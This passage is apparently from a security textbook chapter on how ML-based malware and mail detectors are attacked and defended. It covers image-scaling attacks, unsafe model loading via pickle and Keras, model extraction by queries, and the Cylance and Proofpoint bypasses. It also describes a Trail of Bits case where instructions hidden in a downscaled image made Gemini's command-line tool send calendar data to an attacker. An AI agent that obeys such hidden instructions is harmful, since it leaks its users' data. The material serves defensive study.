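An attacker can therefore make the attack easier by sending a larger picture. Bilinear scaling was the default in both libraries. Pillow, another imaging library, was much safer because all its scaling methods except nearest-neighbour used a wider window the more the picture shrank.

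The attacker has to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model, its features or its training data. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the attack would succeed even against a network that resisted all adversarial examples. Scaling produces a different picture, which the network then labels correctly.

Scaling attacks fall between implementation bugs and crafted inputs. As with a bug, replacing the scaling method corrects the verdict without changing the model's weights. But nearest-neighbour scaling is supposed to ignore most pixels, so there is no mistake in the code to fix. The operator has to treat the weakness as a design fault in the detector, like truncating a large program before reading it.

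Area scaling is the simplest remedy, though Quiring found that it can leave traces of the attack in the picture. These traces weren't enough to produce the attacker's chosen label, but they sometimes prevented the right one. Quiring's alternative replaces each pixel that the scaling method would use with the median of its neighbours before shrinking the picture. An attacker has to change about half of the neighbourhood to control the median, which a person would probably notice. Replacing the pixels takes more computing time, especially for large pictures.

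*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that image-downscaling attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some default settings are vulnerable. Products still had the weakness five years later. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes hiding instructions to a language model in pictures so that they became readable only after software shrank the image. The company's researchers used one of these pictures to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker. That attack also needed a setting that let the tool act without asking the user.

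Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or showing users the image the model receives. A preview doesn't help a mail scanner that works without human review. A phishing detector that takes its own screenshots can do better by capturing the page at the size the model needs.

A safer scaling method may not stop every attack of this kind. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested generated images containing text that a model reads differently at different sizes. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% with generic preprocessing. A defence built for this attack compares the text at high and low resolution and rejects an image if new text appears when it shrinks. It rejected 40% of the attacks, but only 27.5% after the researchers adapted the attack to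 it.

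## Checking libraries and model files, and containing what cannot be fixed

Most of the code in a detector comes from third parties. An operator rarely has time to fuzz every library, but other people have already found many of the faults, so it takes less work to start by checking which known faults the detector contains. Some known faults will have no fix yet, and other faults will still be undiscovered. The operator has to limit the damage that both kinds can do.

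### Listing what the detector runs

The list of components, which engineers call a software bill of materials, should come from the machines that run the detector. Developers' own lists often name only the packages they chose and leave out the packages those depend on, where Xiao and colleagues found all 15 of their CVEs. The list should include parsers, archive tools, the machine-learning framework and the server software that runs the model. For each component, the operator records the exact version, the supplier and the untrusted data it reads. The list should also include each model file, with its format and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

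The operator then looks up each name and version in public databases. OSV, a free database of faults in open-source packages, covers a fault in the PyTorch framework in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) and one in TensorFlow Serving, which runs models for other programs, in OSV's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025). For the Keras framework there is MITRE's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026), an entry in the CVE catalogue itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns Triton, NVIDIA's model server. If the mail service ran all four products, its list might begin like this:

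| Component | Version installed | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2.6.0 | A malicious model file can corrupt memory; version 2.10.0 fixes this |
| Keras | 3.13.0 | A malicious model file can run code; version 3.13.2 fixes this |
| TensorFlow Serving | 2.18.0 | Some JSON requests can crash the server |
| Triton | 26.03 | Highly compressed data can stop the service |
| Parser copied from another project | Unknown | No match, because no database tracks the copy |

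Automatic matching makes mistakes. PyTorch's package name is "torch", but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes the same PyTorch fault under the name "pytorch" and lists only two individual versions, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. A tool that looked up "pytorch" and relied on that list would not flag version 2.6.0. The year in an entry's number can also mislead. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3096* (2026) appeared in July 2026, but TensorFlow's developers fixed the fault in version 2.8.0, which dates from 2022.

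Linux distributors often fix old versions without changing the main version number, so the operator should also check the distributor's tracker. For the PyTorch fault, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the packages in two releases as vulnerable, although PyTorch's developers have fixed the fault in version 2.10.0. On 28 January, a day after publication, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gave the status as "needs evaluation".

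A correct match may still be harmless to a particular detector. Debian's *CVE-2026-2492* describes a TensorFlow fault that an attacker can use only after getting code to run on the same machine, so no email attachment can trigger it by itself. Severity scores don't settle whether a detector is at risk, because they depend on the kind of attack assumed. Huntr, a reward programme for reports of AI bugs, assumed an attack over a network and scored the Keras fault in the table 8.8 out of 10, while the software company Red Hat assumed a local attack and scored it 7.8. The operator knows which assumption fits its own system, and should ask whether anything an outsider sends can reach the faulty code.

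### What 3,049 flaws have in common

A database search finds only what somebody has filed. To estimate how much goes unfiled, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, searched the development history of five open-source projects up to January 2023 for accepted code changes whose descriptions contained words such as "overflow", "crash" or "use after free". Two of the researchers then read and independently labelled the changes, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.895, where 1 is perfect).

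| Project | Flaws found | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

Only 443 of the 3,049 flaws, about 15%, had a CVE. An operator searching for Keras CVEs would have found none and might have concluded that it was the safest of the five. TensorFlow was the only project that published its own security advisories, so its high count probably reflects better record-keeping as well as its size.

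The most common specific flaws were missing checks. The code failed to check a setting of the algorithm in 9.65% of cases, the number of dimensions of a tensor (the array of numbers that a model passes between its layers) in 8.34%, and a tensor's size in 5.90%. These three flaws make up almost a quarter of cases. Memory the program never released, access outside a block of memory and integer overflow came next, at about 5% each. Developers could prevent many of these flaws by checking the size, type and range of each input before using it.

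Lai and colleagues probably undercounted the bugs that matter most for evasion. They searched for terms related to crashes, memory errors and attacks, which a developer might not have used when describing a fix for a wrong prediction. Their total also includes faults that outsiders may be unable to trigger, such as a possible division by zero in a Keras layer that rescales data. The bugs they found are a useful guide to the kinds of mistakes programmers make, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how many ways an attacker could exploit a deployed detector.

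The researchers also read the developers' discussions to find out why repairs were hard. Ordinary software has a known correct output for each input, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a neural network should return, so testers have nothing to check its output against. Some faults appear only on particular hardware. Many patches described the symptom without the cause, and few came with steps to reproduce the fault, which made them hard to review. In one case, OpenCV's developers added a check to prevent a crash in code that used an Intel plug-in. The check slowed the program down and could produce wrong results, so they had to fix the fault again.

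### When loading a model runs code

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code, even if the model itself is only a table of weights. Many Python programs save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can include calls to other functions. The toy detector needs only three weights, a bias and a threshold, but a pickle file containing those five numbers could also contain a command that copies the company's mail to another server. The command would run as soon as the detector loaded its model.

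Keras has a similar weakness because a model can include a Lambda layer, a step that a developer writes in ordinary Python. According to Corgea's *CVE-2026-12481*, Keras stores the compiled code in the model file and rebuilds the function when it loads the file.

The attacker described in the mail scanner's profile can't use this route, because attachments are not model files. It works for an attacker who can get the operator to install a model, for instance by publishing a useful one or taking over a supplier's account.

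Both frameworks offer restricted loading. PyTorch's weights_only setting is meant to limit a file to simple data types, such as lists, dictionaries and tensors, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*. Keras's safe_mode is meant to refuse Lambda layers that contain code. These settings stop the simplest attack, but researchers have found ways to bypass both.

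In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reported that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a model file could run commands even with weights_only switched on. PyTorch's documentation had called this setting safe, as the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* notes. Version 2.6.0 fixed that fault but has the memory fault from January 2026, in which the restricted loader didn't check whether the amount of data a file declared matched the amount it held. OpenCV's developers made much the same mistake when they trusted the number of colours in a BMP image.

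Keras's protection had gaps of several kinds:

- It ignored safe_mode without any warning when it loaded files in the older .h5 format, according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025).
- Its developers' repairs of two earlier faults were incomplete and left a new one, which Cybersecurity Help's *Safe mode and arbitrary code execution in Keras* (2025) describes.
- A model could point to a second model stored elsewhere, in TensorFlow's format, and Keras loaded that one without restriction. This is the fault in the mail service's table.
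- Version 3.14.0 treated a safe_mode setting that nobody had filled in as if somebody had switched it off, as Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* reports. An operator who moved to 3.14.0 to escape the previous fault still didn't have a safe loader.

Programmers can also switch the protection off. HiddenLayer reported in February 2026 that Flair, a library for analysing text, loads PyTorch models with weights_only set to false. An operator who uses Flair to load a language model gets no benefit from the restriction, even with the latest PyTorch installed. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) covers another Keras fault.

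A data-only format is safer than a restricted loader because its files contain no instructions to run. The best known is safetensors, which holds the tensors and a short description of their names, types and sizes. The program that reads the format can still have bugs, and an attacker can still change the numbers in the file. If someone changed the toy detector's weight for encryption calls from +2.0 to −2.0, packed ransomware would score −2.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 and pass. A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss this change because the altered file would contain no code.

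The operator therefore also needs to compare each model file's hash with one obtained from the supplier through a separate channel. This comparison won't detect changes an attacker made before the supplier calculated the hash. The operator can also test each new model on a fixed set of known malicious and benign files before using it.

### Servers and copied code

Pickle is unsafe wherever a program accepts it from outside, including in messages between computers. In *ShadowMQ*, Oligo Security reports that it found the same unsafe combination of pickle and ZeroMQ, a messaging library, in model servers from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the pattern to a fault in Meta's framework for its Llama language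 models.

vLLM versions from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.5 could accept such messages on all the computer's network connections if the operator used the Mooncake add-on. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) gives this fault a severity score of 9.8. These servers mostly run language models, so the risk applies mainly to detectors that use one to judge emails or scripts.

A model server may need repeated updates, as Triton did in 2026. In February, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) described how an attacker could stop the server without logging in. In May, NVIDIA told customers in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) to install version 26.03 or later. Action1's *CVE-2026-24206* describes a set of Triton patches for six faults, including ways to bypass the login and one fault with a severity score of 9.8. By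 July, INCIBE was listing version 26.03 as vulnerable to the compressed-data fault, and AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) announced another update.

These advisories show that the faults existed but contain little information about attacks. The heise online article *Nvidia equips DALI and Triton Inference Server against attacks* reported no signs that anyone had exploited the Triton faults it covered.

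### Whether AI makes these bugs cheaper to find

AI systems have found real bugs of the kinds that affect detectors. Duan and colleagues' language-model tool led to the 43 confirmed issues in Python libraries. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) collect other cases in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. AI agents in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and repaired previously unknown faults. Researchers testing agents on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software projects, came across 15 more. Language models also helped find memory overflows in SQLite, a widely used database library.

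Counts like these show that a language model can now do work that used to take a specialist, such as reading a library's documentation and writing test inputs for each function. They don't include the effort it took to find each bug, or how many false reports somebody had to read first. Finding a bug probably takes less effort than it used to, but none of these results measures how much less.

Defenders can run the same tools, and a library's developers can do so before they release a new version. After finding a bug, developers still have to repair it, and users have to install the repair. Potter and colleagues reviewed 183 publications from 2021 to August 2025 and found no measurable effect of AI on developing or installing repairs. The best AI agents for writing patches scored above 90% on a benchmark that checks whether a patch blocks an exploit written by a person, but below 30% on one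 that attacks the patched program by fuzzing. The benchmarks' different tasks may explain some of this gap, but a patch could also block one known exploit and leave the fault open to others.

The researchers also asked specialists how AI would shift the balance between attackers and defenders. On average, the specialists expected it to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. These figures are rough, because only 34 people completed the survey and the researchers recruited them through colleagues. The models in the study are also more than a year old, and attackers now have better ones.

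Delays in installing fixes are a stronger reason to think that defenders gain less from faster discovery. Keras's developers published a fix for the fault described in HiddenLayer's advisory on 13 August 2025, but HiddenLayer didn't announce the fault until 17 October. During those 65 days, anyone who studied the code change, perhaps with a language model's help, could have worked out the fault, while operators who relied on announcements had no reason to update. Faster discovery helps operators who can install a fix within a day, but it may leave those who have to wait for a Linux distributor worse off.

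### Who has to repair a shared library

Many organisations may have to act on a single fault. Keras's developers repaired the fault in the mail service's table in version 3.13.2. Red Hat, which includes Keras in its OpenShift AI product, had to issue separate updates for two versions of the product. In July 2026 the CVE entry still listed another of its packages as affected. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1462*, no workaround meets the company's standards. A customer using an affected package can't simply install the new Keras and has to wait or isolate the software. Nobody sends out updates for copied code, so whoever copied it has to watch the original project for repairs.

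Stevens and colleagues leave open whether Malheur's developers should have to worry about faults in libarchive, and whether OpenCV should run more slowly for everyone to protect programmers who don't filter their inputs. A library's developers are best placed to repair its code, but only the detector's operator knows the consequences of a wrong result. Each inventory entry should therefore name a staff member who watches for repairs and can take the component out of use.

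Nobody took on that second job for the 2017 bugs. Those that only produced wrong answers received no CVEs, and developers marked many of them WONTFIX, meaning they planned no action.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that people misunderstood the threat. That is probably right, but there are also practical reasons for the developers' decisions. A library's developers can recognise a crash as a fault in any program, whereas the harm from a wrong number depends on how the program uses it. For example, a half-drawn JPEG is a nuisance in a photo album, but it can let an attacker evade a face detector. Extra checks also slow the library down for every user, and most users face no attacker.

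Attitudes may have changed since then, as developers confirmed more than half of the issues that Duan and colleagues reported, most of which involved NaN or infinity. But confirming an issue does not create a CVE, so operators should follow the ordinary bug lists of the few libraries that compute their features, as well as the security databases.

### Containing the faults that remain

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examine machine-learning products with millions of users and argue that designers should assume some components are insecure and build the system to stay secure anyway. In these products, weaknesses often arose where ordinary code combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next received data it was not designed for.

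A mail service can apply this idea first to its parsers, which handle files from strangers. It should parse each attachment in a separate process with no network connection, then delete the process. The process should return only a list of features, and the scanner should check that the list has the right length and contains no NaN or impossible values. An attacker who takes over the parser can still report E = 0 for their own ransomware, but isolation stops them from changing the features of other people's files, which is what the Malheur exploit did.

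Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs. The parser needs to read one attachment, but it doesn't need to read stored mail or write to the model file. The model server should accept connections only from the scanner, which would have kept outsiders from reaching vLLM's open connections. If the operator can't avoid using a pickle model, a separate, isolated machine can load it, convert it to a data-only format and pass on the result.

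The service also needs a rule for files that crash the parser or exceed its time limit. Delivering these files would give attackers an easy way past the detector. If 0.05% of harmless attachments fail this way, blocking them all would add about 500 false alerts a day to the detector's 999. A reasonable compromise is to try a second parser and hold the file if that fails too. The service should also limit how many times it retries a file, or an attacker could stop everybody's mail with one file that repeatedly crashes the parser.

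Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This would hamper an attacker who must find a crafted input by trial and error, but it would do much less against one who has already tested an exploit for a parser bug offline.

### Staged updates and the CrowdStrike outage

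These updates can also cause failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its product for detecting attacks on individual computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the detection rules in this update referred to 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory it was not allowed to access. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because the rules in them accepted anything as the 21st value. No attacker was involved, and although Falcon does use learned models, this was not a machine-learning bug.

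This small fault did so much damage because part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole computer. In an ordinary program, the same error would normally have stopped only that program. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they started, and staff had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike had also sent the rules to all its customers at once. If it had first sent them to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

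The mail service should treat new rules, thresholds and model files as carefully as new code. It can install each one on a single server first, then compare that server's error rate and its verdicts on a fixed set of files with those of the other servers. For a routine update, it can wait a day before installing it on the rest. When attackers are already exploiting a fault, it may wait only an hour, and hold every attachment of the affected type until all its servers have the repair.

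## What an outsider can learn from a closed detector

Patching and isolation protect the software around a model, but a detector still has to return answers. Anyone with black-box access can use those answers to work out how the hidden model behaves. The number of queries this takes depends mainly on how much information each answer contains.

### Four scores or ten verdicts

Suppose the toy detector returns exact scores, and an outsider knows its three features but not their weights. The outsider builds four harmless test programs:

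| Test program | Score returned | What the outsider can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | −1.5 | The bias is −1.5 |
| Encryption calls only | 0.5 | E has a weight of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| Packed code only | 0.0 | P has a weight of 0.0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Ten ordinary strings only | −2.5 | S has a weight of (−2.5 + 1.5) / 10 = −0.1 |

The outsider now has the whole model and can try out altered ransomware at home without sending anything more to the detector.

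The same method works on any weighted sum. A model with d features has d weights and a bias, so d + 1 suitable queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call this model extraction. They tested it on logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability p. An attacker can reverse the conversion:

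log(p / (1 − p)) = weighted sum + bias

Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with the original on every input the researchers tested. The models classified things like incomes and mushrooms, and the researchers could set each feature directly.

If the toy detector returns only a verdict, the outsider can still search for the point where the verdict changes. They know that the detector flags packed ransomware with no ordinary strings, and suppose they find that it passes the same program with 1,024. They try 512 strings, which passes, so the boundary must lie in the lower half. They keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range, and find that 256, 128, 64 and 32 strings pass, 16 fail, 24 and 20 pass, and 18 and 19 fail. Each verdict halves the range, so ten queries narrow it from 1,024 strings to one and show that 20 strings are enough and 19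 are not.

A second search with unpacked ransomware finds the boundary at five strings, so packing counts about as much as 15 strings. The outsider can't tell that the weights are 1.5 and −0.1, because multiplying every weight and the bias by ten wouldn't change any verdict. But the relative weights are enough to choose the easiest way to evade the detector.

### Searching without copying the model

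Lowd and Meek worked out this kind of attack in 2005. Their attacker starts with one item that the filter flags and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time. When the verdict flips, the attacker knows that the last feature changed matters to the filter. The attacker then measures the other features against it with searches like the one above.

This works if features can take any value. A word in an email is either present or absent, which leaves no range to search. For such features, Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

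Lowd and Meek's second method works without that knowledge. It starts with a legitimate message and makes it more like the desired spam one change at a time, keeping each change only if the filter still passes the message. It also tries to replace two of the remaining differences from the desired spam with a single new one. If every change takes the same effort, the final message differs from the desired spam by at most twice the smallest number of changes needed to pass the filter.

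They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could alter only ordinary English words:

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
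| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

Maximum entropy is another model that adds up weights. In more than half of the runs, the attacker came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. These figures exclude runs that never started because no swap of words in the message body changed the verdict. That happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

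With 300 test messages, the mail scanner's attacker couldn't complete even the median attack on the weaker filter. This should reassure a defender only a little, because Lowd and Meek designed their methods to be easy to analyse and expected an attacker who knew about spam to need far fewer queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends their result beyond weighted sums to some detectors with curved boundaries, again without requiring the attacker to reconstruct the whole boundary.

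### What a score is worth

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how much harder extraction becomes when a service withholds its scores:

| Model | Answers | Average queries | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Scores | 41 | Agrees on all tested inputs |
| Logistic regression | Labels | 827 | Agrees on more than 99% |
| Small neural networks | Scores | 5,410 | Agrees on more than 99.9% |
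| Small neural networks | Labels | 108,200 | Agrees on about 99% |

Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 20 in both cases. Recovering the weights of the logistic regression models accurately from labels, using Lowd and Meek's method, took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as with scores.

Rounding the scores gave less protection. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack, and with two or three places it still worked much better than an attack that used only labels. The toy detector shows why. If it rounded its scores to whole numbers, adding one string would usually change nothing. But adding 1,000 strings would lower the packed ransomware's score from 2 to −98, and dividing that fall of 100 by 1,000 gives the weight to within 1%. This trick would be more limited against a model whose output stays between 0 and 1.

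The researchers also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which ran models for customers. Copying one of the Amazon models took 650 queries and 70 seconds. They had trained the target models themselves in their own accounts, so they tested the services' interfaces but not anyone's security product. They suspected that collections of models, such as random forests, would be harder to copy, but didn't test any.

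### Attacking a copy

An attacker who can't reconstruct the model exactly can train a substitute model on the detector's answers, craft inputs that fool the substitute, and send those inputs to the detector. The attack succeeds if the inputs transfer, meaning they fool both models.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on a handwritten-digit classifier, a neural network hosted by the company MetaMind. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the target label them and trained a substitute on the answers. Then they made a copy of each image, altered slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, had the target label the copies and trained the substitute again on the larger collection. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds brought it to 6,400 images.

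The substitute recognised only 67% of digits, compared with the target's 95%, but the target still misread 78.72% of the images that the researchers crafted using the substitute. When they started from 150 images in a standard collection instead, the target misread 84.24%. With 800 queries to each, they made a model hosted by Amazon misread 96.19% of crafted images and one hosted by Google misread 88.94%. The researchers discarded the probabilities that Amazon returned, so the attack used only labels.

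An attacker can also use a substitute to get past defences that merely hide a model's gradient, because the substitute has a gradient of its own. Papernot and colleagues found that defensive distillation stopped their attack when they aimed it directly at the protected model, but not when they used a substitute. A model adversarially trained on small alterations misread 71.25% of images crafted on the substitute with larger ones. Training on larger alterations cut the attack's success rate to 1.31% against alterations of the same size as those in training, and to 10.30% against still larger ones.

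These success rates are weak evidence about malware scanners. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, and the digit was still legible. The services also misread 5% to 8% of unaltered digits.

### Why security detectors give less uniform results

A substitute helps only if it responds to the same changes as the target. Suppose an attacker trains a substitute whose score falls when a file contains ordinary strings, and so adds 20 of them to the ransomware. If the target uses only encryption calls and packing, its score will stay at 2.0. Unpacking the code, however, would lower the score by 1.5 on both detectors.

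Evasion can also transfer mostly in one direction. Most of the PDFs that Xu and colleagues altered to evade Hidost had variants that also evaded the PDFRate imitation, but almost none of those altered to evade the imitation also evaded Hidost.

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker chooses the feature values, from indirect queries, in which the attacker submits an item and the service computes the features. Most of their results are for direct queries. An outsider testing a malware scanner usually has to query it indirectly by submitting files, and each file must produce the intended features without unwanted side effects.

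MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration against a Kaspersky antivirus product. Researchers scanned a collection of malicious and clean files with the product, trained a substitute model on its verdicts and altered malware to fool the substitute. Most of the altered files also evaded the product's cloud model. The researchers could study what the product measured because it computed its features on the user's computer before sending them to the cloud.

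In the other case, researchers attacked a detector of network traffic between malware and its operators. They trained their substitute on about 60 million packet headers obtained elsewhere, so they needed queries only to test and adjust the crafted packets. Both cases show that transfer can work against security detectors, but the catalogue gives no exact success rate for either. It also collects attacks that succeeded, so it can't show how often others fail.

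### Cylance: a bias that fitted many files

In July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced a way to get known malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network. The product's owner, BlackBerry Cylance, promoted it as able to catch previously unseen malware.

Skylight's researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, had a copy of Cylance's antivirus software and could test it as often as they liked. According to MITRE ATLAS, they also read Cylance's patents and public talks, and switched on detailed logging that showed how the product scored files. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the scores ran from −1,000 for the worst files to 1,000 for the safest. The product considered about 4 million features, so they expected to spend weeks or months finding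 the important ones.

The researchers found that Cylance had given certain families of legitimate programs special treatment to avoid false alarms, and that a favourable result from this part of the product could override the main model. They copied strings from one favoured program, an online game, and attached them to malicious files without changing the malicious code. The score for WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545, and the score for Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −799 to 998.

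The same strings worked on many unrelated files, so an attacker didn't need a new search for each one. Skylight's attack succeeded with all ten of the most common malware programs in May 2019. For a larger set of 384 files, Vice reports a success rate of about 84%, while Skylight's post says "close to 90%". BlackBerry Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50%. The company may have tested different files, but even 50% is high for such a simple attack. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the attack and the written account together took about a week.

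Skylight published without warning the company first, because the researchers didn't regard the weakness as a software vulnerability. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed a problem and promised an automatic fix. On 21 July, three days after publication, the company denied that the bypass was universal and said it worked against one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. It had already corrected the scoring in its cloud service and planned to update customers' computers within days.

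That reply is partly fair, because some of the altered files were still blocked. But Skylight had also run altered malware on a machine with the full product switched on, and Vice reports that nothing stopped it. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but the AI took precedence over them. He accepted that training might have "overestimated the goodness" of some features.

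To fix the detector, the company added controls to the parser to detect tampering, strengthened the model against features with too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy had predicted that a real fix would be difficult, because the bias towards games existed to prevent false positives. None of the published accounts gives the false-positive rate before and after the fix, so nobody outside the company can tell how the fix affected it.

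In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop attacks using the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough freedom to tamper. It based this on attacks against neural networks for face and image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files were as easy to manipulate. Pierazzi and colleagues' results on Android apps, from the same year, support this concern. CERT advised customers to install the patch and add other layers of detection, such as a mail or web filter.

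### Proofpoint: scores in the email headers

Researchers at a security firm, which PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* identifies as Silent Break Security, noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the messages it delivered. Headers hold technical information that mail programs normally hide, but any recipient can read them, so someone could send messages to an account they controlled and see how the filter had rated each one.

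The researchers sent many emails and collected the results. The headers contained several scores, so they looked for the one that best reflected a message's overall safety. It usually fell between 1 and 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, and used it offline to find words that raised or lowered the predicted score. Then they wrote malicious emails that received higher scores from the real filter.

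They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers versions of the filter up to 8 September 2019. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists a low severity score, 3.7 out of 10. The low rating is understandable because a leaked score does no harm by itself, but it doesn't reflect how much easier the leak makes a later attack.

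The evidence is thinner than in the Cylance case. MITRE ATLAS reports that the crafted emails got past the filter, but neither it nor the vulnerability database gives the number of emails the researchers sent or the share that got through. The case still shows that researchers could build a useful copy of a commercial filter from its output, without access to its code or training data.

Proofpoint's leak received a CVE but Cylance's bias did not, although only the Cylance attack has a published success rate. An operator who checked a vulnerability database would have found the leak and missed the bias, which has more evidence of harm.

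### Making queries less useful

The easiest defence is to remove scores from anything an outsider can see. For the mail service, this means deleting them from headers, bounce messages and error pages. Analysts need scores to decide which alerts to review first, but outsiders don't. Removing them helps even though attacks can work with verdicts alone. Without scores, the two published attacks that McFadden and colleagues tested did about as well as random changes, though an attack designed to use only verdicts did much better.

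A limit on queries helps most when each query reveals little. With 300 messages, an attacker could run the ten-step search 30 times, which is more than enough for the toy detector, but couldn't copy even an average logistic regression model from labels. But McFadden and colleagues' attack needed at most 20 submissions per app, and a mail service can't limit ordinary customers to 20 attachments. Even if it did, an attacker could get 300 attempts by opening 15 accounts. A limit also does nothing when the attacker has the product on their own computer, as Skylight did, or can train a substitute on data from elsewhere.

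The service can also look for a series of similar queries. The ten files in the string search are nearly identical, so a monitor that compared each attachment with recent ones could detect the pattern. It would be less likely to detect Tramèr and colleagues' extraction attack, because that attacker can choose all the queries in advance and at random. Papernot and colleagues argue that their queries would be hard to detect because an attacker can spread them over many users, though they didn't test this against a monitor. The service could respond by comparing attachments across accounts instead of within each one.

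Such a monitor would face the same base-rate problem as the detector. Many businesses send thousands of nearly identical invoices, which could look like probing. Suppose 100,000 accounts send attachments in a day and ten of them are probing the detector. A monitor that caught all ten and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 110 alerts, of which only 9% would be real. The service should therefore respond mildly, such as by delaying the verdict or sending the attachment to a second scanner. Facebook's varying responses to spam make probing harder in a similar way.

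It is hard to keep a detector's features secret. Lowd and Meek's attacker knew only 1,000 common words out of almost 290,000 features, but needed a median of 12 changes to get past the maximum entropy filter, compared with 10 for an attacker who had a whole dictionary. Amazon didn't fully document how its service prepared data, but Tramèr and colleagues worked out enough of this for their attack by searching for input values at which the output jumped. A mail service that computes features on its own servers can protect them better than a product that computes them on the customer's machine, where an attacker can study the program.

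### Whether secrecy protects or only delays

Critics of secrecy can point out that Skylight took about a week to bypass a product with 4 million features. They can also cite the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a key. Unlike a key, a detector's weights and features are not short, easy to guard or easy to replace, and every answer the detector gives reveals a little about them.

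Google's secret-key scrambling for its file-type model comes closest to following that principle. It reduced evasion in tests where the attacker knew the method but not the key. Replacing the key would take more work than in cryptography, because the model was trained on data scrambled with the old key and would need retraining.

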